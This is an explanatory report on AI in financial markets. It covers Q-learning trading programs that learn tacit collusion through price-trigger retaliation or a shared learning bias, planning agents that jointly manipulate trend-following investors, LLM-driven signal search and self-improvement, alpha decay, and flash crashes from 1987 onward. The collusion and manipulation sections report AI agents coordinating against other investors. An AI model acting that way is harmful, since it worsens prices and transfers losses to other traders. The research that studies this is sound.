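The researchers set α, the weight on the latest experience, at 0.01 and ρ, the weight on future profits, at 0.95. Suppose an order has a rating of 100, earns a profit of 10 and leads to a situation where the highest-rated order also has a rating of 100. Its new rating is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (10 + 0.95 × 100) = 100.05. The programs mostly try orders at random at first, then increasingly choose the order with the highest rating.

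The researchers measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level toward those of a perfect cartel, in which the speculators act as one:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. In the two-firm example, a profit of $17,500 each would give Δ = 0.75. The programs came close to that value in a market with little noise, where they earned about 10% more than under competition.

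### Retaliation in quiet markets

In this quiet market, noise traders' orders were roughly a thousandth of the size of a speculator's, so the price revealed how aggressively the speculators had traded. The programs used what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They placed small orders as long as the last price had moved only moderately in response to the asset's value. After an unusually large move, they placed large orders for a round or two, which reduced everyone's profits.

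The programs learned this behavior without any concept of punishment. During early trial and error, large orders were profitable against rivals that were also trading at random, so every program rated them highly. Once all the programs regularly placed large orders, profits fell and so did those ratings. Eventually, the programs rated small orders higher after a moderate price move. When they all placed small orders after such moves, the price kept moving moderately and small orders stayed profitable. After a large price move, the programs still rated large orders highest.

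Dou and colleagues checked this explanation by disturbing the trained programs. When random orders moved the price very slightly, the speculators did not react. Larger disturbances of very different sizes all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next round. When the researchers forced one speculator to place a larger order, it earned more in that round, but both then traded aggressively in the next round and earned less than usual. In the most telling test, the researchers trained programs without access to the last price, and the extra profits disappeared.

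The two-firm example shows why noise matters. Cheating gains a firm $2,250 now. Two rounds of punishment cost it $2,000 each, which is worth

2,000 × (0.95 + 0.95²) = $3,705

when future profits are weighted as in the experiments. The threat therefore works only if cheating raises the chance of punishment by at least 2,250 / 3,705, or 61 percentage points. If random orders cause most price moves, a rival can't tell cheating from chance, and the threat fails.

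### A shared mistake in noisy markets

The speculators also earned more than competition would allow in a noisy market, where the random orders were about as large as their own. When the researchers forced one speculator to trade more aggressively, it made more money and the other lost some, but the other didn't retaliate or change its behaviour. The first then went back to its smaller orders, even though the larger order had earned more.

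The cause was a bias in how the programs learned. Suppose that in the two-firm example, the rival buys 30,000 shares and noise traders are equally likely to push the price up or down by 80 cents. A firm that also buys 30,000 shares either loses $6,000 or gains $42,000, for an average gain of $18,000. A firm that buys 45,000 either loses $15,750 or gains $56,250, for an average gain of $20,250. The larger order earns more on average but risks a bigger loss.

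After a run of bad luck, a program gives the larger order a low rating and stops choosing it, so the rating is never corrected. After a run of good luck, it rates the order too highly, but it keeps choosing the order, and the new results gradually correct the rating. Luck affects the results of large orders more, so the programs wrongly abandon them more often. If all the speculators do this, they all trade cautiously, and each profits because the others do.

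Dou and colleagues call the first route to higher profits "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The two are strongest at opposite ends of the noise scale, and profits are closest to the competitive level in between. Retaliation also requires many information-insensitive investors. When there are few, the market maker focuses on inferring the true value from the orders it receives. Speculators must then trade cautiously to protect their information, and they can learn too little about a rival's orders from the price. In such markets, the shared mistake occurred at every level of noise.

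In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion" because to collude is to have a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves deny that there was any agreement or intent. The objection is reasonable in ordinary language, especially for the shared mistake, in which no speculator responds to what another does. But the researchers define collusion by behaviour and profits, and other investors lose the same amount whatever we call it.

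### Who pays when rivals hold back

In the quiet market, each speculator earned about 54 units per round, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. In the noisy market, the speculators earned the same, but 88 units came from those investors and 20 from noise traders. Market makers roughly broke even in both. Much of these losses would have occurred even if the speculators had competed, because they know more than the people they trade with. Collusion increased the losses in the quiet market by about a tenth.

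Prices were also less accurate under collusion. In the two-firm example, the true value is $1.20 above the starting price. Competition raises the price by 80 cents, leaving an error of 40 cents, while collusion raises it by only 60 cents, leaving an error of 60 cents. Dou and colleagues found that stronger collusion went with larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, whichever mechanism produced the collusion.

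These results are evidence against the claim that programs which model their rivals must escalate. Better information about a rival's behaviour helped the speculators hold back. Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that in both cases the programs stopped acting aggressively, and that "in the long run, it's good for them". Outsiders can still suffer, but differently than in an arms race. In these experiments the firms kept the money and investors got worse prices, while in a race firms spend their profits on equipment and investors may get better prices.

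In an earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) tested whether speculators would race to use better learning methods. They let each program adjust the setting that determines how accurately it learns. A speculator could earn more by switching to a more advanced method if its rivals kept theirs, but the rivals would then have to follow, and nearly everyone's profit would disappear. The programs often settled on less advanced methods.

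Trading firms still have a reason to improve their systems, because they compete to forecast prices. XTX Markets and Jane Street use much of their computing power for this. The speculators in these experiments have no reason to compete over forecasts, because they already know the asset's true value. A firm could spend heavily to predict prices better than its rivals and still use a trading program that has learned to place cautious orders.

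### Speculators that plan ahead

The Q-learning programs react only to the current situation. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes the researchers' later work, in which speculators can plan ahead, anticipating how today's trades will affect later prices. These programs learned to manipulate the market together, again without communicating.

The simulated market includes trend followers, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Suppose good news raises an asset's true value from $100 to $101. The planning speculators buy heavily and push the price to $103. The rise attracts trend followers, and the speculators sell to them before the price returns to $101. They can do the same in reverse after bad news. Goldstein described the coordinated selling as a "crash-like reversal". Unlike a crash in which many programs happen to sell at the same time,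 this reversal is part of a price cycle that the speculators profit from as a whole.

This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far too high, each speculator can gain by selling before the others. The others also have little way to punish a speculator who spoils the plan early, because that stops a large bubble from forming. According to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), a summary of a talk by Dou, the programs overcame these problems with a more complex set of price triggers. They converged on this behaviour when trend-following was strong.

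Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) also presents the manipulation of trend-following investors as the main danger. This work comes closer to the runaway scenario than the earlier experiments, because more capable programs found a more harmful strategy. But the speculators were still cooperating, and their profits depended on investors who kept chasing prices. Those profits would shrink if the investors lost their money or learned to stop.

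### Would real trading programs learn this?

The study may not overestimate collusion, even though the simplicity of its learners is an obvious reason for doubt. When Dou and colleagues gave the programs a longer history of prices or more information about past orders, retaliation became more effective and profits rose. The shared mistake is more fragile, because a speculator with a better learning method could discover that larger orders pay. Competition would then force the others to follow, unless all the speculators avoided such methods.

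Training time is a more serious problem. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and waited until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. This took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. A program that traded once a second during US market hours would need more than three years to complete 20 million rounds and about 8,500 years to complete 50 billion.

Dou and colleagues reply that firms usually train such programs in simulated markets before using them with real money. But the programs in their experiments learned together in the same market. A real firm doesn't have its rivals' programs, so it would have to train against imitations, and its program might not learn to cooperate with the real ones. Cooperation would be more likely if several firms used similar learning systems, which the researchers consider plausible because traders often build on the same underlying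 models.

Most of the experiments also have only two speculators. In tests with up to nine, collusion generally weakened as the number grew. Thousands of firms trade in a real market, though only a few may matter in a particular kind of trading, as in the London speed races.

Goldstein argues that results from AI experiments should carry over to real markets because a program, unlike a human volunteer, can't react to knowing that it is in a laboratory. This removes one source of error, but the simulated market may still differ from a real one in ways that change what the program learns. He also acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't yet test the result directly.

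Human traders offer a partial precedent. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that market makers in many heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Prices moved in steps of an eighth at the time, so this kept the spread at 25 cents or more. The researchers could find the pattern because the quotes were public. Cautious trading by speculators would be much harder to find, because an outsider would need to know the speculators' private information to work out how large their orders should have been.

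## Could trading systems improve themselves, and would the gains compound?

Trading programs already improve with little human help. Language models can invent trading signals, test them on past prices and keep the best ones. In one careful comparison, systems that repeated this search every year beat one that searched only once. But no published test shows these improvements leading to further improvements over several rounds, as the runaway scenario requires.

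People use "self-improvement" for three different activities in trading:

- A firm retrains a model on newer data. The model might give recent price rises less weight this year than last, but its inputs and method stay the same.
- A program searches for new signals or faster code and keeps whatever scores best. The firm's collection of signals grows, while the search program stays the same.
- A system uses the results of its searches to become better at searching. Gains could then compound, provided each round helps the next one enough.

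### What automated search has found

A trading signal is a formula that ranks shares by their expected returns. An investor buys the shares at the top and bets against those at the bottom. *AlphaAgent* (2025) divides the search for signals between three agents, each run by a language model. The first proposes an idea, for example that shares near their ten-day high tend to keep rising. The second writes it as a formula and records which formulas worked or failed. The third runs a backtest, which calculates how the formula would have performed on past data, and the results guide the next round. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) also describes systems that create new formulas from old ones and systems that adapt published strategies.

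Researchers usually judge the results by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. The US stock market has had a long-run ratio of roughly 0.4. In *Beyond Prompting*, Huang and Fan (2026) reported a ratio of 2.75 and a return of 54.81% for a portfolio of signals that their agent found in US shares. They also reported that it remained profitable after trading costs.

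Results from China were more modest. In *QuantaAlpha*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise and recombine whole searches, including the idea, the formula and the test. They searched for trading signals in data on 300 large Chinese companies from 2016 to 2020, used 2021 data to remove near-duplicates, and tested the signals on data from 2022 to 2025. The portfolio earned 4.68% a year and at its worst fell 11.8% from a peak. The same signals beat the US S&P 500 index by a total of 19.1% over four years. Han and colleagues say trading costs and live performance still need checking.

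*Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* (Pan, Ding and Giesecke, 2026) compared six search systems on the same US data. The researchers built one of these, SEADS, and reconstructed the other five, including those of Huang and Fan and of Han and colleagues. Each system could propose 300 signals based on data from 2010 to 2019, and the researchers tested the surviving signals on later years. Depending on the system, the average signal had a Sharpe ratio between −0.01 and 0.41 on a dataset of about 400 known company characteristics, and between −0.08 and 0.16 on a dataset of more basic variables.

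In Pan and colleagues' test, Huang and Fan's system had a ratio of 0.41, far below 2.75. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 2.75 describes a whole portfolio and 0.41 describes a typical single signal. Pan and colleagues also used different data and had to rebuild the system from its written description. Even so, their test doesn't independently support a ratio as high as 2.75.

A second experiment separated the effect of retraining from the effect of search. Pan and colleagues built a model that used only the 400 known characteristics and updated their weights every four months. It reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.62 in the years up to 2025. Adding signals from a single SEADS search raised the ratio to 0.71. When SEADS searched again every year, the ratio rose to 0.96. Four rival systems that also repeated their searches reached 0.82 to 0.91. Continued search helped much more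 than retraining a fixed set of signals.

These figures leave out trading costs, which could be high for signals that often change the ranking of shares. The researchers also used one current language model, GPT-5.2, for every year of the test. They didn't give it the later returns directly, but it may have learned from its training text which kinds of signal worked in those years. They ran each version three times on the same market history, so the agreement between runs doesn't show whether the results would be similar in another period.

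### Can a system learn to search better?

SEADS learns a little from experience within a search. It keeps a log of every attempt, and when a formula narrowly fails, it tries to repair the particular fault. On the 400-characteristic dataset, its average signal had a Sharpe ratio of 0.25. The ratio fell to 0.10 without the log and to 0.08 without the repairs. But the language model and the rules for accepting signals never changed. SEADS also carried its signals and lessons from one year's search to the next, but the experiment did not separate the benefit of those lessons from the benefit of searching again.

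*AlphaDiverse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a system that improves its own ability to improve. The researchers used records of many searches to train two language models, one that plans a search and one that carries it out. They then continued the training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded signals that predicted well and differed from one another. They froze the models before testing them on a later period. Across four groups of Chinese shares, the system explored more widely and its predictions were competitive with those of other methods.

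The study also reports that long searches tend to return to a few ideas that worked before. A system that learns mainly from its successes may therefore try a narrower range of ideas, and Wang and colleagues had to reward variety to prevent this. Their experiment shows that records of past searches can help train a better searcher. To show that the gains compound, an experiment would have to use the improved system's records for a second round of training, then repeat the process for a third, without the gains dying out.

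*Alpha-R1* (2025) mentions other attempts to train the searching model on its own backtests. The paper's system trains a language model for the narrower job of choosing which existing signals suit current market conditions.

### How a slow system can design a fast one

The early objection that learned models are too slow for the fastest trading doesn't apply to designing strategies in advance. Suppose a language model spends two minutes on each of 300 ideas, or ten hours in all. The best idea might be to buy a fund whenever the matching future rises by one price step and there are more bids than offers. The trading program then only has to compare a few numbers, which a specialised chip can do in well under a microsecond. SEADS's signals are also short formulas that run without a language model.

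The same applies to the code itself. Trading firms keep theirs secret, so the public evidence comes from AI developers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that recent language models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fail at complex debugging. Optimisation suits automated search because a firm can immediately time new code to see whether it is faster.

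However, faster code can only cut reaction time so far. Suppose a trading system takes 30 microseconds to react, 10 in software and 20 in network equipment. If a language model doubles the speed of the software, the reaction time falls to 25 microseconds. Two more doublings bring it to 22.5 and then 21.25. Each doubling saves half as much time as the last, and the total can't fall below 20 unless the equipment gets faster too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" because progress is rapid until the part that AI can't improve limits it. A spurt could still matter to a firm that loses races by 5 microseconds.

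### More searching, more false winners

New signals are harder to check than new code, because a formula can fit the past by luck. Suppose a system proposes 300 signals, of which only three are genuine, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 1. It tests them all on ten years of data. The measured ratios of the 297 worthless signals will scatter around zero, with a standard deviation of

1 / √10 = 0.32.

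A common statistical test accepts any signal with a ratio above 0.52, a level that a worthless signal reaches 5% of the time. About 15 worthless signals will pass along with the three genuine ones, so five out of six signals that pass are worthless. The highest ratio among the worthless signals will typically be about 0.9, nearly as high as a genuine signal's.

The remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, which SEADS does automatically. The table shows the evidence needed to keep the chance of accepting even one worthless signal at about 5%. The last column shows how much data a genuine signal with a ratio of 1 needs for a 50% chance of passing.

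| Signals tested | Sharpe ratio needed over ten years | Data a genuine signal needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 3 years |
| 300 | 1.14 | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 1.47 | 22 years |

More computers could raise the number of tests from 300 to 30,000 in a day, but collecting nine more years of market data would still take nine years. Programs for chess and Go could improve quickly by playing millions of games against themselves, because a simulated game follows the same rules as a real one. But simulated prices contain only the patterns their designers put in, so a program can't use them to discover how real investors behave.

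This problem is smaller in fast trading. A strategy that makes thousands of small trades a day can have a Sharpe ratio of 5, and it would need only about ten months of data to pass the strictest test in the table. Self-improvement could therefore go faster in high-frequency trading than in slower investment. But each race is worth little, typically about £2 in London, and a program that becomes very good at winning races soon has little left to gain.

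### Why a good signal earns less over time

Even a genuine signal fades once others know about it. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) followed 97 published signals for US shares. Average returns were 26% lower between the end of the original researchers' data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A signal that had earned 10% a year would have earned 7.4% and then 4.2%. Signals that had looked profitable only by chance can explain at most the first fall. McLean and Pontiff attributed the rest to investors who had read the research and traded on it.

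A strategy also reduces its own returns as it grows. In the earlier example of a share worth $1.20 more than its price, every 1,000 shares bought raised the price by a cent. A firm with no rivals earns $27,000 by buying 30,000 shares and $36,000 by buying 60,000. If it buys 90,000, its profit falls to $27,000, and at 120,000 it earns nothing. Traders use the term "capacity" for the most money a strategy can profitably invest. A firm that has doubled its money can't double its profit by making the same trades at twice the size, so it has to find new ones.

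Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) explained why this process doesn't eliminate all profit. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would pay for research, and prices would then stop reflecting it. Prices must therefore stay wrong by just enough for traders to recover the cost of their research. The next table shows how this works for the same share. Each firm that discovers the gap trades for its own profit, and firms keep joining until the profit just covers the cost of the research.

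| Research cost per firm | Firms that find the gap | Gap left in the price | Combined trading profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 5 | 20 cents | $20,000 |
| $1,000 | 11 | 10 cents | $11,000 |
| $250 | 23 | 5 cents | $5,750 |

When AI makes research sixteen times cheaper, more firms take part and the price becomes more accurate, but their combined profit falls by over two-thirds. This is close to the opposite of compounding, because each improvement in research leaves less money to pay for the next.

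The example assumes that cheaper research only sends more firms after the same gap. Cheaper research might also make it worthwhile to study thousands of small companies or obscure markets that nobody had examined, and total profits could then grow for a while. New gaps also keep appearing as companies change and inexperienced investors make mistakes. Better research can help firms profit from these gaps sooner, but it has little influence on how many appear.

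### The case for faster alpha decay

Alpha is return beyond what a strategy's risk would earn, and alpha decay is its decline as others discover the same pattern. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, argue that AI speeds up this decline so much that it defeats its own purpose. Their central formula gives the time a signal takes to lose half its excess return:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ).

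Here, θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade without AI traders, and δ is the extra rate caused by AI traders acting on it. The extra rate rises with the number of firms that use AI and with the similarity of their predictions. With θ at 0.012 and δ at zero, the signal's half-life is 58 months. If δ is 0.0265, the half-life falls to 18 months.

Retraining can't restore such a signal, because a retrained model learns from prices that AI traders have already partly corrected. In Meng and Chen's model, the signal in those prices would have θ / (θ + δ) of its original strength, or about 31% in this example. As old signals weaken, firms concentrate on the remaining ones, which then fade sooner too.

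Meng and Chen expect firms to keep spending on AI even after it stops adding to their combined profits, because any firm that stopped would fall behind. They call this a "Red Queen" equilibrium, after Lewis Carroll's character, who has to run to stay in place. Part of the excess spending in their model comes from assuming that managers fear for their careers if they act differently from their peers. If the argument is right, trading systems could keep getting better without making their owners any richer.

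The evidence is much weaker than the argument. Meng and Chen report that investors' portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, but this figure comes from a simulation that they adjusted to resemble real filings. The decline in hedge funds' alpha is simulated too. The 18-month half-life is an input to their model, an estimate of how fast recent signals fade, and they calculated δ from it. They also propose testing the theory on real funds, for instance by comparing funds that trade on text with other funds after the release of ChatGPT, but they give only the results they expect and no estimates.

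They also cite the collusion experiments by Dou and colleagues as a case of AI traders compressing returns, although collusion raised the speculators' profits.

The prediction that AI will make firms' strategies similar is also open to question. Meng and Chen argue that firms share the same data, copy one another's methods and can imitate a new signal within days. But Pan and colleagues tested six systems on the same data, with the same language model in those that used one, and some found much more original signals than others. On the more basic dataset, the correlation between a typical signal and its closest match was 0.46 for SEADS and 0.81 for Huang and Fan's system. AI probably shortens the life of widely known signals, as McLean and Pontiff's results suggest, but Meng and Chen don't establish by how much.

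### Improvement from outside trading

Despite these limits, trading firms could still get better AI from someone else. The language models that search for signals are general-purpose systems that their developers improve mainly for other customers, so progress would continue even if trading profits shrank. A large trading firm could also build such a model itself, as the founder of High-Flyer did through a separate company. The strongest reason to expect trading systems to improve without limit is that the compounding wouldn't have to happen within trading.

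Better language models may not yet help much with finding trading signals. *AlphaSchema* (2026) gave several language models the same plans for signals in the Chinese stock market, and the resulting signals predicted returns about equally well. But in that system, a separate statistical model learns which ideas are promising, and the language model only turns them into formulas. A more capable language model might add much more if it also chose the ideas and judged the evidence.

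It is also uncertain whether general AI is improving itself in a way that compounds. Cunningham and colleagues modelled a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. They estimated that the acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%. At that strength, each gain leads to another about 0.6 times as large, so the gains shrink and add up to about two and a half times the first one.

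Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. Technical workers in one survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported about four times for a 2026 model, but such self-reports are hard to interpret. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that each year AI developers need a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same ability. If developers need only a tenth, as one estimate cited by the researchers suggests, the threshold falls to about 7% with everything else unchanged, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. If research effort has been growing faster than the researchers assumed, the threshold is higher.

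In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), whether gains compound depends on how much harder further progress becomes and also on how long an improvement takes to speed up later research. An AI developer can tell almost immediately whether code runs faster, while a trading firm may wait years to learn whether a new signal was genuine.

If general AI began to improve itself rapidly, trading firms would benefit, but firms that bought the same models would get each improvement at about the same time. Much of the benefit would then take the form of more accurate prices, as Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies. A firm with exclusive use of a better model would be in a stronger position. Such a model might reject implausible trading ideas before testing them, so that fewer strategies looked profitable by chance in the same data, but the firm would still have to wait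 for new market data to confirm the rest.

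## What happened in the flash crashes, and what caused them?

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. High-frequency trading did not exist yet, but some of the selling followed a mathematical rule. Many pension funds used a strategy called portfolio insurance, which limits a fund's losses by selling shares, or futures on a share index, as prices fall.

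In a simple version, a fund of $100 million must never be worth less than $80 million. Its rule is to hold three times the difference in shares, which is $60 million at the start, and the rest in cash. If share prices fall 10%, the fund is worth $94 million and should hold

3 × (94 − 80) = $42 million

in shares. It still has $54 million, so it sells $12 million. If many funds follow the same rule and their sales push prices down another 5%, this fund has to sell $4.2 million more.

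A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady reported in 1988 that portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day. This was over 40% of futures trading, excluding trades that floor traders made for themselves. Other investors knew the insurers' selling rule and sold ahead of them, much as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model of predatory trading.

Portfolio insurance does not explain the whole crash. The economist Richard Roll pointed out that 19 of 23 national stock markets fell more than 20% that month, and portfolio insurance was rare outside the United States. Prices also recovered much more slowly than in a flash crash, where they bounce back within minutes. The Dow took about two years to regain its earlier peak.

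### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. They then fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the two US market regulators, published a reconstruction that September. Its main events were these:

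| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they bought earlier, and the E-mini price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
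| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini price soon starts to rise |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, trade for one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the drop |

The regulators did not name the seller. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) said that other reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager. The company owned shares and was selling futures to protect itself against a further fall.

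The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Once in the previous twelve months, the company had taken over five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mix of manual orders and programs that also considered price and time. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

A volume rule can lead a program to sell too much when trading is heavy but few people want to buy. On 6 May, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders who bought contracts and resold them to one another within moments, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds before the pause, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Under the 9% rule, that much trading would allow the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts, twelve times as many as the firms had absorbed.

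Meanwhile, buyers were disappearing. By 2:45:28, the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $57 million. That was less than 1% of the number of contracts bid for that morning. Another large sale could have pushed the price down much further.

The exchange's computer was already set to stop trading for five seconds if the next trades would move the E-mini by more than six index points at once. Traders could still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. Enough buyers returned for the price to stabilise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, maintained that its markets had functioned properly all day.

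### Shares for a penny

Individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could check whether the data were wrong or the firm was taking too much risk. Some firms then offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and others withdrew. Investors' stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it falls to a chosen price, arrived when there were few bids left.

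Market makers who had to keep a quote in the order book at all times often used a "stub quote", such as a bid of one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. Once the real bids were gone, an order to sell at any price could be filled at the stub quote.

The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that fell sharply, but other exchanges didn't have to do the same. According to CME Group, New York switched Procter & Gamble's shares to slower trading at 2:45:52, but orders went to exchanges with fewer buyers, where the price fell to $39.37 at 2:47:15. That was more than a third below its price earlier in the day. By then, the futures had already been rising for over a minute and a half.

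Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. Many of the trades came from individual investors. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades, so someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $17, or 57.5% below the earlier price, did not.

### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

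*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, using records that identified the buying and selling accounts. The researchers classified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders because these bought and sold all day but held few contracts at any time. On the three days before the crash, such accounts made about 34% of all trades by volume. About 200 other accounts followed a similar pattern but traded much less, and the researchers called them market makers.

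The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. As prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. These firms usually buy the difference, but they did not have nearly enough capacity. Other traders bought most of it, and many of them probably sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the fall from futures to the stock market.

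The researchers then tested whether either group changed its behaviour. For every second, they compared the change in a group's holdings with its previous holdings and with price changes over the last 20 seconds. On ordinary days, market makers tended to buy as the price fell, while high-frequency traders tended to buy as it rose and sell as it fell. During the crash, the market makers' pattern changed significantly, but the high-frequency traders' did not while prices were falling.

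High-frequency traders' normal pattern resembles sniping, because they took old offers just before those offers became out of date. They usually made 34% of the purchases that accepted a standing offer at the best price. Their share rose to 58% in the last 100 contracts before that price increased, then fell to 15% in the next 100 after the rise.

Firms that traded as usual could therefore still have worsened the crash. A firm that sells slightly ahead of a fall does little damage when thousands of bids are waiting, but the same sale can push the price down sharply when only a few remain. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published paper avoids causal claims because traders' holdings and prices affect each other. It also covers only completed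 trades, so it can't show how quickly firms cancelled their offers.

Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues (2018) studied how high-frequency traders on Nasdaq responded to sudden price moves. When a single share moved sharply, they usually traded against the move, which helped stabilise the price. When several shares moved at once, they mostly traded in the same direction as the move. So we can't assume that traders who help stabilise prices in small disturbances will do the same in a large one.

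### The size of the sale and the broken links

Waddell & Reed said in its defence that its sale made up only about 1% of the day's E-mini trading, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The timing of the sale also raises doubts about its importance. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the price reached its lowest point, and it sold the other 40,000 under the same rule after the five-second pause, while the price was recovering.

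Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program had never pushed the price down, because it only posted offers and waited for buyers. Nanex put more blame on delayed price data and floods of orders that overloaded the system. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that only about half of the program's orders set a price limit. The others were orders to sell immediately at whatever price was available.

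In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen suggest why a sale of this size could do so much damage. Normally, if heavy selling makes the E-mini slightly cheap in Chicago, arbitrage traders buy it there and sell the matching SPY fund in New Jersey, which connects the seller to buyers in both places. If the arbitrage traders stop, a large seller in one market "only meets local buyers" (Menkveld, 2017), and there may be few of them.

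Menkveld and Yueshen looked for this breakdown by comparing prices across exchanges. In their summary for INSEAD Knowledge, they report that prices stopped matching just before the crash, and that the first shares to show the problem were also the first to crash. Early figures in SEC slides from that month are consistent with this. At their lowest, the S&P 500 index was down 8.58% and the SPY fund was down 10.12%, a gap that arbitrage traders would normally close almost at once.

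The arbitrage traders had good reasons to stop, because an arbitrage trade needs both halves, and a trader who suspects that an exchange will cancel one could be left holding the other during a crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", since whatever frightened the arbitrage traders might also have driven away other buyers.

This account and the regulators' finding that arbitrage traders spread the selling from futures to shares can both be true if they describe different minutes of the crash. The arbitrage traders could have absorbed much of the sale early on and passed it to the stock market, then withdrawn when prices became unreliable, leaving almost no buyers for the last few thousand contracts.

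### The trader in west London

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. The CFTC alleged that his program placed several large sell orders slightly above the best price and moved them whenever the market moved, to keep anyone from trading with them. On 6 May 2010, these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of visible offers to sell. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times that day. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

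False sell orders could have made the crash worse by causing programs that read the order book to lower or withdraw their bids. The CFTC argued that Sarao contributed to the order book imbalance, which was one of the conditions for the crash.

But he switched the program off at 2:40, more than five minutes before the price reached its low. His false orders were gone during the worst 15 seconds, when prices fell faster than before. He also used similar methods for years without causing another such crash. His guilty plea establishes that he spoofed the market, but it is much harder to prove what the market would have done without him.

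The best-supported explanation is that the crash came from a combination of factors: traders were nervous, a large sale was executed using a badly chosen rule, and the firms that normally buy or connect buyers with sellers withdrew. Sarao probably mattered less than any of these. Because the crash happened only once, we can't tell whether it would still have happened if one of these factors had been missing.

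### Five later failures

Markets have had several other sudden disruptions since 2010. Two of the best documented each began with a mistake at a single firm, while others had no single cause.

| Event | Size | Duration | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Moves of over 10% in 37 US shares | 45 minutes | One firm |
| US Treasury bonds, October 2014 | Ten-year yield moved 0.16 percentage points and back | 12 minutes | Interaction between firms |
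| Sterling, October 2016 | Fell about 9% against the dollar | Most of the fall in under a minute | Interaction between firms |
| European shares, May 2022 | Stockholm's main index fell nearly 8% | Minutes | One firm |
| Cryptocurrencies, October 2025 | Bitcoin fell about 14%, some smaller coins over 50% | Worst within an hour | Interaction between traders and exchanges |

Knight Capital's accident began when a technician copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old order-sending function, and the eighth server still contained that function. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August 2012, the old code kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer detect that the customers' orders had already been filled.

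The SEC found that 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 shares. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the old function run on those servers too. By the time they stopped it, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it would have to buy back. The SEC put the loss at over $460 million. It fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls, including its failure to respond properly to 97 automatic emails that had mentioned the error before the market opened.

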